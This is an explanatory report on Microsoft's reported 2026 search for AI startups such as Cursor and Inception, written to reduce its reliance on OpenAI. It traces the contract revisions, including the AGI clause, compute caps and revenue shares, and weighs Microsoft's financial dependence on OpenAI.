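# Microsoft's search for AI startups to reduce its reliance on OpenAI

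## What Reuters reported in May 2026, and the background

Microsoft, the American software company, builds many of its artificial intelligence (AI) products on models from OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that makes ChatGPT. On 13 May 2026, Deepa Seetharaman and Milana Vinn reported in Reuters' *Exclusive-Microsoft eyeing startup deals for life after OpenAI* that Microsoft was looking for AI startups to buy as it prepared for a future without OpenAI. They named Cursor and Inception. Cursor makes a popular AI assistant for programmers, and Microsoft had already given up on buying it. Inception, which a Stanford University team founded in 2024, is a small company that builds language models by an unusual method. Microsoft was still talking to Inception, but the talks might not lead to a deal.

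Almost everything new in the story came from people whom the reporters did not name. The number of people differs from claim to claim:

| Claim | Unnamed people behind it |
|---|---|
| Microsoft is looking for AI startups, to prepare for a future independent of OpenAI | 5 |
| Purchases could bring in talent and help Microsoft build a cutting-edge model by 2027 | 3 |
| Microsoft considered buying Cursor in spring 2026 | 4 |
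| It backed away because staff feared that regulators would object, since Microsoft owns GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant | 3 |
| Microsoft is in talks with Inception | 3 |
| SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, also courted Inception | 3 |
| Microsoft faces strong competition for deals, notably from SpaceX | 2 |
| Microsoft's contract with OpenAI once barred it from building a competing foundation model | 2 |
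| Inception has hired a bank and wants more than $1 billion | 1 |
| Any purchase would add to the work of Microsoft's existing AI teams | 1 |

The three people who explained the aims were among the five who described the search, so adding up the table's column overstates the number of sources. Reuters also did not say which side of the talks most of them were on. This matters particularly for the asking price, which came from one person familiar with the startup, because a seller that has just hired a bank benefits when buyers hear of a rival bidder and a price above $1 billion.

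### What has since come out on the record

Cursor and Inception declined to comment to Reuters, and SpaceX did not immediately respond. Two days later, an update to MT Newswires' *Microsoft Explores AI Startup Deals as It Broadens Strategy Beyond OpenAI* (2026) reported that Microsoft also declined to comment.

Microsoft's leaders have been much more open about the aim. The 2027 target comes from a March 2026 memo by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft is quietly shopping for an OpenAI replacement*. In August, Ali Farhadi, who leads the company's Superintelligence team, told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that its long-term mission was self-sufficiency. These statements show that the motive Reuters' sources gave was company policy, though they don't prove that Microsoft was shopping for startups in May.

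SpaceX, the rival bidder for Cursor, announced in April that it had the right to buy the startup or to pay $10 billion to work with it, and told regulators in June that it would go ahead with the purchase for $60 billion, according to the Washington radio station WTOP (2026). The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). This fits Reuters' account that other buyers wanted the startup. Microsoft's own interest, and the worry about regulators that ended it, are still known only from Reuters' unnamed sources.

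More unnamed sources have since supported the Inception claim. The Information's *Nvidia Nears Acquisition of Diffusion AI Developer for More Than $500 Million* (November 2026) cites three people who said the chipmaker Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy the startup. The Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 adds in *英偉達洽談至少5億收購Inception* (2026) that Microsoft had earlier shown interest in a similar deal. Nvidia's offer of $500 million or more, plus bonuses for staff who meet set goals, may have been well below the price Inception reportedly wanted in May.

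The background figures on Microsoft's spending are better established. Microsoft's filing for the quarter to March 2026 disclosed that it had paid OpenAI $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. On the day the Reuters story ran, Michael Wetter, Microsoft's head of corporate development, testified in court that the company's total spending on OpenAI came to "upwards of $100 billion". GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, explained that this figure runs to the end of June 2026 and includes the $13 billion, the data-centre equipment and the cost of hosting OpenAI's work. Reuters wrote that Microsoft "has spent" the money, which is slightly too strong, since the total includes sums promised but not yet paid.

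### Microsoft, OpenAI and how they came together

Microsoft told investors that its revenue passed $331 billion in the financial year that ended in June 2026. More than $100 billion of that came from Azure, its cloud business, which rents out computers in Microsoft's data centres and grew by 41%. Satya Nadella is the chief executive. Suleyman, who co-founded the laboratory DeepMind (now part of Google) and then the startup Inflection, joined in 2024 to run consumer AI and reports directly to Nadella, according to 新浪网's *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软* (2026). His division, Microsoft AI, builds the company's own AI models, whose names begin with MAI.

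Microsoft partnered with OpenAI because it could not develop the AI it wanted itself, or could not do so fast enough. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, and Amy Hood, its finance chief, asked the board to approve a $1 billion investment. Their memo became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. In it Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead by training AI on machines of its own design. He wrote that without OpenAI, Microsoft had "gaps in experience and talent" that would make its own programme slow and risky. He also wanted a customer whose demands would teach Azure's engineers what to build. The board agreed to the deal, which gave Microsoft exclusive access to OpenAI's technology and guaranteed OpenAI a supply of computing. GeekWire reported that within six months the two companies had built a supercomputer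 on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT.

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in OpenAI in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Shopifreaks' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella testifies in Musk v. Altman trial* (2026). Nadella saw the danger early. In an April 2022 email, which Musk's lawyer read into evidence, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had built its personal computers around Microsoft's operating system in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the better business. On the witness stand, Nadella called the investment in OpenAI a "one-way door", GeekWire reported. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Its success made Microsoft look like an AI pioneer and brought Azure a wave of new business, but it also made OpenAI far too big to serve as another company's research department. OpenAI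 soon needed more computing power than Microsoft could supply, while Microsoft grew frustrated with limits on what it could build.

Scott's reason for investing in 2019 was a shortage of talent. In 2026, after Microsoft had spent many billions of dollars, Reuters' sources gave the same shortage as a reason for buying startups.

### Models, and the ways to make money from them

A language model is a program that reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Its parameters are numbers that determine which token it writes next, and they are close to random when training starts. During training, the developer has the model predict each next token in a huge quantity of text, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions to make the right tokens more likely. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Developers count it in floating-point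 operations, which are single additions or multiplications.

A common rule of thumb puts the compute for training at about six operations per parameter for each token of text:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this rule, a model with 1 trillion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. (Many recent designs use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those count.) A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. Researchers told Reuters that some leading laboratories were building models of around 10 trillion parameters, up from about 1 trillion three years earlier. With the same training text, that increase alone multiplies the compute by ten. Parameters measure a model's size, although Reuters called them a measure of its sophistication, and a well-trained small model can beat a badly trained large one. Still,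 the growth gives some idea of why catching up is expensive.

Microsoft makes money from models in several ways, which news coverage tends not to distinguish. Training a model means paying for researchers, data and compute before there is anything to sell, but the developer owns the result and decides what to improve next. A company that licenses a model avoids most of that spending and pays to use someone else's model in its own products, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models in its Copilot assistants. However, it must wait for the owner to produce the next version and must keep its right to use the model.

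Microsoft also resells OpenAI's models through Azure to other businesses, which build their own software on them. For three years Microsoft was the only cloud provider that could do this, The Information reported in May 2026, but businesses still bought more access from OpenAI directly. OpenAI is also an Azure customer, renting its machines to train and run models. A good in-house model can replace a licensed one, but it does not replace OpenAI's business as a customer, and Azure still needs to offer the models that other businesses ask for.

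### Three meanings of independence

When people write that Microsoft wants to be independent of OpenAI, they may mean any of three things.

Microsoft's legal freedom to build its own models depends on its contract with OpenAI. Two of Reuters' sources said that Microsoft had once agreed not to build a foundation model (a large general model that other products can run on) to compete with OpenAI's. A new agreement in October 2025 let Microsoft pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. By June 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) described Microsoft as free to compete with OpenAI directly. Buying a startup doesn't expand this freedom, but a startup's researchers would have had little room to work under the earlier restriction.

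In 2019, Scott found that Microsoft lacked the technical ability to train a frontier model, meaning the people, methods, data and compute. Technical ability is the only one of the three that buying a startup could improve much, and even then a purchase brings mostly people and methods. The chips and data centres have to come from elsewhere. One can test technical ability by comparing Microsoft's best model with the best from other laboratories, though a fair comparison is hard to run.

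Microsoft's income depends partly on OpenAI, and it would lose sales if OpenAI failed or moved its business to another cloud. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, according to a summary of its annual report by the Polish site CentrumXP. Microsoft would still have this exposure even if it trained the best model in the world.

The three can even conflict. The October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft more freedom to build and to compete with OpenAI. But OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, which gave Microsoft more reason to want OpenAI to prosper.

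### Timeline, October 2025 to December 2026

- October 2025: Microsoft and OpenAI signed their new agreement, under which Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI. Microsoft told investors that it had extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.
- November 2025: Microsoft set up the MAI Superintelligence team under Suleyman. Its venture fund, M12, joined a $50 million funding round for Inception.
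- March 2026: Suleyman's memo set 2027 as the target for a frontier model.
- April 2026: The Superintelligence team shipped three models, for transcription, speech and images, as The Next Web reported. SpaceX announced its right to buy Cursor. On 27 April Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their contract again, and Microsoft's licence stopped being exclusive.
- 13 May 2026: Reuters published its story. Microsoft's refusal to comment followed on 15 May.
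- June 2026: Microsoft presented a language model of its own, MAI-Thinking-1, at its Build conference for developers, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026).
- July 2026: Microsoft began to run some features of its apps on MAI models in place of OpenAI's and those of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, as Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, reported. The products were Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot, according to Sunil (2026), in *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic models with its own AI in Excel, Outlook*.
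- 14 August 2026: SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor.
- October 2026: Inception, still on its own, released a new model, which Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, covered on the 20th.
- November 2026: Microsoft Research's AI Frontiers lab moved into Microsoft AI. The researcher John Langford said the move exposed a dispute over whether to scale up models or pursue research, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). At its Ignite conference Microsoft presented seven more models, for uses such as coding, security and voice, as Akten (2026), in *Microsoft Kendi Yapay Zeka Modellerini Tanıttı*, reported. News of Nvidia's talks with Inception came out around the 20th.
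- Early December 2026: Microsoft owned neither Cursor nor Inception.

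## How the contract with OpenAI bound Microsoft and how it was loosened

Microsoft and OpenAI signed their first agreement in 2019. Their amendment of 27 April 2026 was at least the third revision since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The companies announce these revisions in short summaries, and most of what outsiders know about the older terms comes from reporters.

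The contract refers repeatedly to OpenAI's API and IP. The API (application programming interface) lets another company's software send text to a model and get an answer back. Most businesses that build on OpenAI's models use it. The IP (intellectual property) covers the models, the code that runs them and the methods that produced them.

| | 2019 to 2024 | January 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 27 April 2026 |
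|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sell OpenAI's models | OpenAI, and Microsoft through Azure; no other cloud | No change | API products only on Azure, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | OpenAI through any cloud; Microsoft through Azure |
| Who supplies OpenAI's computing | Microsoft | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | Any provider, but OpenAI commits to $250 billion more of Azure services | Any provider, with Microsoft as the "primary cloud partner" |
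| What Microsoft may build | No AGI before 2030 and no model above a compute cap, by press accounts | No change announced | AGI, alone or with others; compute thresholds apply if it uses OpenAI's IP | No change announced |
| How long Microsoft's licence runs | Through 2030, with a cut-off at AGI | Through 2030, with a cut-off at AGI | Models and products through 2032; research methods until verified AGI or 2030 | Models and products through 2032, now non-exclusive |
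| Who pays a revenue share | Each pays the other | Each pays the other | Each pays the other, until verified AGI | Only OpenAI pays, through 2030 and up to a cap |
| What a declaration of AGI would change | OpenAI decides alone; Microsoft loses later models | No change | A panel must verify it; Microsoft loses exclusivity, the revenue share and research methods but keeps the models | Nothing in the revenue share; exclusivity has already gone |

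### The original terms

In July 2019 OpenAI said that it needed a lot of money for computing and that the obvious way to earn it was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". Instead, it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

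Accounts differ on when the arrangement became exclusive. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) dates it to Microsoft's first investment in 2019, while SiliconANGLE reports that Microsoft became the exclusive cloud provider in 2023. By 2023, Microsoft was the only company supplying OpenAI's computing, and no other cloud could offer the OpenAI API.

In return, Microsoft accepted a limit on its own research, which reports describe differently. The Information reported that the contract barred Microsoft from building AGI until 2030, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. One unnamed person told Business Insider the same, according to the news digest Briefly. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a narrower ban on using OpenAI's research to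 develop AGI independently. In May 2026, two sources told Reuters of a ban on building any foundation model that would compete with OpenAI's.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the contract kept Microsoft out of AGI research and capped the computing it could put into any one model. Suleyman told them, "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation."

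These descriptions may all refer to one restriction. A ban on AGI would be hard to enforce by itself because nobody agrees on what counts as AGI, but the two companies could measure a cap on computing operations. A low enough cap would also keep Microsoft from building a general model to rival OpenAI's, because the best models take the most compute. This is a guess, since neither company has published the clause or the number in it.

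The unit of the cap isn't entirely clear either. Goldman and Kahn say that the contract measured it in FLOPS, the number of calculations per second, and add that this roughly stands for the total computing used in training. A cap on speed, unlike a cap on the total, would have let Microsoft do more computing by training for longer. For example, a machine that performs 10¹⁹ useful operations per second completes about 6 × 10²⁵ in 70 days, roughly what it takes to train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text.

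### The AGI clause

The original contract also limited Microsoft's commercial rights to technology OpenAI developed before reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare that AGI had arrived, after which Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to all later ones, according to TechRepublic.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is a poor test for a commercial contract because the two companies could argue for years over "most" and "outperform". In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a financial test, according to documents that The Information described in December 2024 and Willison quotes. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors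 were entitled, about $100 billion.

Read strictly, the profit test protected Microsoft for a long time, because OpenAI was nowhere near such profits. But the reported wording concerned what the systems had the *ability* to earn, so OpenAI could in principle have declared AGI based on a forecast. TechRepublic treats the profit threshold and the board's declaration as alternative triggers, but the documents seem to make the threshold a condition of the declaration. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, and that observers saw the clause as a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights.

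The clause let OpenAI choose when to cut off Microsoft's supply of new models, and the cap barred Microsoft until 2030 from training a replacement large enough to compete.

### January 2025: OpenAI gets more computing

In January 2025 the companies loosened only the terms on computing supply. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would replace its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business first and could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. The announcement came with the launch of Stargate, a project to build very large data centres for OpenAI with other partners.

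OpenAI wanted the change because it was short of computing capacity. Windows Central recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about Microsoft's ability to meet the company's needs. Microsoft gave up relatively little, because the exclusive right to supply OpenAI was worth less when Microsoft could not meet the demand, and OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure at the same time.

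The other terms stayed in force through 2030. Microsoft kept its rights to use OpenAI's models and infrastructure in products such as Copilot, the API remained exclusive to Azure, and the two companies continued to share revenue with each other. Microsoft announced nothing about its own freedom to build models, but later accounts of the bar imply that it was still in place.

### The bargaining of 2025

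OpenAI next wanted to turn its for-profit arm, which a nonprofit controlled, into a more ordinary company that could eventually sell shares to the public. It needed approval from Microsoft, its largest outside investor. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft withheld approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. The Decoder also mentioned rumours that OpenAI was considering legal action against Microsoft over anti-competitive conduct.

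Each company could therefore seriously harm the other. OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI, and Microsoft could hold up OpenAI's reorganisation and future stock-market listing. On 11 September 2025 they signed a non-binding memorandum, which OpenAI (2025) announced in three sentences without giving any terms. The binding agreement followed on 28 October.

### October 2025: the terms in detail

Microsoft supported the reorganisation, and its investment became a stake in the new OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders). OpenAI (2025) put the stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. Not counting OpenAI's latest funding rounds, Microsoft had held 32.5%. Its share shrank further as OpenAI raised more money. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026),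 its annual report to the US securities regulator, puts the share at approximately 25% in the year to June 2026.

Under the October terms, OpenAI could still decide when to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI did not announce who would sit on the panel or what test they would apply. Even so, the change removed most of the danger for Microsoft, because OpenAI could no longer trigger the clause alone. Microsoft would also lose less if the panel verified a declaration. It would give up its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods, but keep its licence to the models.

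That licence now ran through 2032, two years longer than before, and covered models that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails". It no longer covered any consumer hardware that OpenAI might make.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research were shorter. OpenAI defined research IP as the confidential methods it uses to develop models, and Microsoft keeps access to them until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first. The definition excludes a model's architecture (its design), its weights (the bulk of its parameters), the code for running and fine-tuning it, and data-centre technology, all of which Microsoft retains for longer. From 2031 at the latest, Microsoft could therefore go on running and adapting OpenAI's models but would no longer see how OpenAI develops new ones. Microsoft wants to train its own frontier model by 2027. Unless the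 panel verifies AGI before then, its researchers can still learn from OpenAI's methods, which may be worth more to them than the finished models.

The line between the two categories of IP is unclear. OpenAI gave models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research IP, but it excluded weights from that category, and internal models have weights too. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI computing, also found the distinction unclear. This could become a serious question if OpenAI reserves its strongest models for its own use, as the leading laboratories now do.

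### Freedom to build, and the compute thresholds

For Microsoft's own models, the most important term in the October agreement allowed it to work towards AGI by itself or with other companies. Any model that it builds for this purpose with OpenAI's IP, before anyone has declared AGI, must stay within compute thresholds, which OpenAI described as significantly larger than the systems that trained the leading models of the day.

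Microsoft can build a model as large as it can afford if the model uses none of OpenAI's technology, but models that do use it are limited in size until AGI is declared. It may be hard to tell which models are limited, because Microsoft has had access to OpenAI's models and code for years, and an engineer who has read that code may reuse an idea without noticing. Microsoft would lower this risk by starting from the work of a startup that developed its own methods with people who never worked with OpenAI's. This may be a legal reason to buy such a startup, although the companies have not said how they would decide whether a model uses OpenAI's IP.

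The ceiling also becomes more restrictive as leading models grow. Researchers described to Reuters a growth in parameters that multiplies training compute by about ten every three years. If the ceiling were ten times the largest training run of October 2025, leading models would reach it in late 2028 at that pace, or earlier if developers also trained them on more text. The real figure is secret, so nobody outside the two companies can tell whether it would constrain the model Microsoft wants by 2027.

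Suleyman has described the October 2025 agreement as freeing Microsoft. On 6 November he announced the Superintelligence team, and told Goldman and Kahn that the new terms gave Microsoft a "best-of-both environment", in which it could build superintelligence independently and still collaborate with OpenAI. He said Microsoft now had to "train frontier models of all scales" with its own data and compute, in remarks also reported in *Microsoft gains AGI independence under new deal with OpenAI* (Çelebi, 2025). About six months after the agreement, he was still saying that Microsoft had been "set free", according to The Executive Brief's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft was “set free” from OpenAI six months ago*, a secondhand summary of a VentureBeat article.

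The published terms support Suleyman's main point, because the permission to pursue AGI independently was new. His account is also convenient for him, since it attributes Microsoft's lack of a frontier model to a contract. In 2019 Scott had blamed gaps in experience and talent, which a new contract could not fill. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft would need several years to be fully on the path to self-sufficiency, and that the work had required heavy spending on chips.

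OpenAI got a good deal of freedom in exchange:

- It could buy computing from anyone, because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, although OpenAI also contracted to buy the additional $250 billion of Azure services.
- It could develop products jointly with other companies. API products of this kind had to run on Azure, but others could run anywhere. Neowin's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise historic partnership* gives the example of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which OpenAI could now host on Google's cloud.
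- It could sell API access to US national security agencies on any cloud.
- It could release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, if they met certain capability criteria.

### Amazon and the meaning of "stateless"

The split between API products and everything else came under strain after four months. In February 2026 OpenAI reached a $50 billion agreement with Amazon, whose cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), competes with Azure. On 27 February, the day OpenAI announced its new funding and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement to reassure anyone who thought the Amazon deal had replaced theirs.

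Microsoft and OpenAI wrote that "collaborations like the partnership between OpenAI and Amazon were always contemplated" under their existing agreements. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, and the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it stayed the same. Microsoft would also receive a share of what OpenAI earned through other clouds, as it always had, so it stood to make some money from Amazon's sales of OpenAI's products.

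The statement described Azure as the exclusive provider of stateless APIs. A stateless service keeps nothing after it answers a request, so the customer's software must resend the whole conversation each time. A stateful service stores the conversation, or the progress of a long task, on the provider's machines. This suits AI agents, which work through many steps without a person typing each one. Even if Amazon's customers reached OpenAI's models through a joint product, any stateless calls would still run on Azure.

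In October the companies had reserved "API products" for Azure without limiting this to stateless ones. The February wording left open who could host a stateful API, which mattered commercially because businesses were starting to buy agents. Frontier, OpenAI's agent platform for businesses, would stay on Azure, but the statement did not rule out a different stateful product on AWS.

The arrangement did not last long. According to The Information's reporting, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI's plan to offer AI products on AWS set off the next renegotiation because Microsoft feared that the plan might breach the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly worked out the changes themselves over a few weeks. Windows Central quoted an internal OpenAI memo, leaked in April, in which the writer called customer demand since the Amazon agreement "frankly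 staggering". OpenAI evidently wanted to sell to businesses that already bought their computing from Amazon, and a rule that sent much of that work to Azure made this harder.

### April 2026: the end of exclusivity

The amendment of 27 April settled the question by dropping the distinction. OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now serve all its products to customers through any cloud provider. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) points out that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud. The amendment was therefore partly Microsoft's approval of business already under way.

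Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products will appear first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Foley takes "cannot and chooses not to" to mean "unable or unwilling", which is probably what the companies intended, since a company that cannot do something has no choice to make. On that reading, Microsoft can decline to host any product, but it cannot delay OpenAI by doing so.

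Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032, but OpenAI can now grant the same rights to others. Microsoft can keep putting the models into its software, and competitors may be able to put them into theirs.

Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, The Decoder reports. OpenAI still pays Microsoft the same percentage of its own revenue as before, which Ars Technica puts at 20%. If a business spends $100 on OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft now keeps all of it instead of passing on $20. If the business spends $100 with OpenAI directly, Microsoft still receives $20.

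Those payments will end in 2030, or earlier if they reach a total cap. The companies did not disclose the cap, but one person familiar with the arrangement told The Information that it was $38 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). At 20%, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of sales. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. That implies uncapped payments of about $135 billion on sales of about $675 billion, which would require very rapid growth.

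Microsoft also gained some certainty. Under the October terms, the payments would have stopped as soon as the panel verified AGI. The payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". For example, if OpenAI had reached AGI in 2027, Microsoft might have collected less under the old contract than under the capped one. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Reuters noted that a known limit on what it owes Microsoft could improve its pitch to investors.

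### Whether the AGI clause is really dead

Willison and The Verge both read the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause. They are surely right about the parts of the clause that once worried Microsoft. The October agreement had already extended the licence to models built after AGI, and the April amendment separated the revenue share from AGI. Exclusivity, which was due to last until AGI, ended in April 2026.

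OpenAI did not say in April what had happened to two smaller terms of the October agreement. One tied Microsoft's access to research methods to the panel's verdict, and the other applied the compute thresholds only before a declaration of AGI. In April OpenAI wrote only of a licence for "models and products", so the partners might have kept either term unchanged, dropped it or given it a fixed date. Both terms directly affect how Microsoft trains its own models, which makes it hard to judge how free the company now is.

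No later amendment is publicly known. In its annual report of 29 July 2026, Microsoft still described the October 2025 contract as the definitive agreement and named no newer one in its note on the investment. On 30 October, the French news site 24matins described the relationship as less exclusive than before, but still counted the $250 billion Azure purchase among its terms (*OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois*, 2026).

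### Did Microsoft "lose" OpenAI?

Microsoft lost its exclusive rights to OpenAI's business, though after April 2026 people commonly said it had lost OpenAI altogether. It no longer has the sole right to supply OpenAI's computing, or even a first claim on new orders, and other clouds can now offer the API. Those rights were valuable, particularly to Azure's salespeople, who could once tell customers that no other cloud offered the best-known models.

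Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology is better protected than it was in 2024, because OpenAI can no longer end it by declaring that it has achieved AGI, and the licence lasts two years longer. Microsoft is also now free to compete with OpenAI. It still owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so it profits when OpenAI sells through Amazon, and OpenAI must still buy large amounts of computing from it. On the day of the amendment, Noles (2026) wrote in *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* that the companies were "not breaking up", and the terms support this.

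Microsoft is also using the licence. Two days after the amendment, it told investors on its quarterly call that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and lower the cost of running them. One example was Researcher, a Copilot feature that now adjusts how much reasoning it does to the complexity of a request. That kind of change would be harder for a company that only had API access.

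The licence gives Microsoft no say in what OpenAI builds next, and it expires in 2032. Neither company has announced whether Microsoft may then keep using the models it already has. If Microsoft meets its 2027 target, it will have about five years to run its own frontier model alongside OpenAI's and gradually move its products over. If it misses by several years, it will have to negotiate an extension with a company that has many other customers and needs Microsoft far less than it did in 2019.

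## How much of Microsoft's AI business depends on OpenAI

Microsoft depends on OpenAI as a supplier of models and as a customer that rents computing capacity from Azure and pays Microsoft a share of its sales. Microsoft would need other models if OpenAI fell behind its rivals or the licence to OpenAI's models ran out, and it would need other customers for its data centres if OpenAI ran short of money or moved its computing elsewhere.

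Buying a startup could reduce Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI's models, but not on its payments. Even if Microsoft replaced every OpenAI model in its products, OpenAI would still rent the same machines from Microsoft and owe it the same percentage of sales. Training a replacement would also take up chips that Microsoft could otherwise rent out. Customers already want more Azure capacity than Microsoft can supply, according to a summary of the October 2026 earnings call in AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

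### What each figure measures

| Amount | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $11.8 billion of $13 billion | Money Microsoft has paid to OpenAI, out of what it promised | To March 2026 |
| More than $100 billion | Microsoft's investment plus the cost of infrastructure and hosting | Total given in court in May 2026, including sums not yet paid |
| More than $30 billion | Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI's technology and from OpenAI's own spending | Total reported in May 2026 |
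| $24.1 billion | Microsoft's revenue from its commercial agreements with OpenAI | Year to June 2026 |
| $10 billion | The same | July to September 2026 |

The first two amounts are costs, which Reuters took from an April filing and Wetter's testimony. CentrumXP noted that the annual report in July gave a higher figure for the amount paid, $11.9 billion.

The Information reported the $30 billion figure the day before Wetter testified. Much of the $100 billion went on data-centre equipment that will earn rent for years, and the $13 billion bought a stake that the October 2025 agreement valued at $135 billion. The $70 billion difference between the $100 billion and the $30 billion is therefore not Microsoft's loss on OpenAI.

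The $30 billion also combines the two kinds of dependence, because it includes both what other businesses paid Microsoft for OpenAI's technology and what OpenAI itself paid Microsoft. The $24.1 billion is a better measure of OpenAI as a customer, because it covers Azure services and the revenue share but excludes other businesses' payments for OpenAI's models on Azure.

By this measure, the dependence is growing. The $24.1 billion was about 7% of Microsoft's revenue for the year and averaged $6 billion a quarter. In the next quarter the figure was $10 billion, or 11% of revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that this is more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) put Azure's revenue that quarter at $33.17 billion, so OpenAI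 could account for up to 30% of it. The true proportion is probably lower, because some of the $10 billion is revenue share, which Microsoft may not count as Azure revenue.

OpenAI had not yet paid all of this. It owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up 20% from $6 billion in June, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That is about 66 days of bills at the quarter's rate of sales. Quarterly revenue also rose well above the previous year's average, so the balance alone does not show that OpenAI is paying late.

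Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* argues that Microsoft finances some of its own AI revenue, because it invests in its largest AI customer. This argument was strong in the early years, when most of OpenAI's money came from Microsoft, but it is much weaker for recent sales. Between the April filing and the annual report, the total Microsoft had paid into OpenAI rose by only about $0.1 billion, while OpenAI was buying billions of dollars of services each quarter. Most of the money for those purchases must have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors.

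### The 70% estimate

In August, soon after the annual report came out, Corden (2026) reported an analysis of Microsoft's filings which found that around 70% of Microsoft's AI business still depends entirely on OpenAI. Newsquawk gave the same percentage alongside the $24.1 billion. Newsquawk's headline attributes the claim to Microsoft, but Microsoft seems to have disclosed only the dollar amount, and the percentage looks like an outside analyst's calculation.

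The calculation is probably a simple division:

OpenAI's share = revenue from OpenAI ÷ Microsoft's total AI revenue

If $24.1 billion is 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue for the year, the total was about $34 billion. That is close to the last total Microsoft had announced, an annual run rate that Nadella said in April had passed $37 billion, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). A run rate is sales over a short recent period, scaled up to a full year. $24.1 billion is only 65% of $37 billion, so the analyst may have started from the run rate and lowered it because sales were smaller earlier in the year.

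The estimate could be wrong in several ways:

- The total is a guess. If Microsoft's AI revenue for the year was really $30 billion, OpenAI's share was 80%. If it was $40 billion, the share was 60%.
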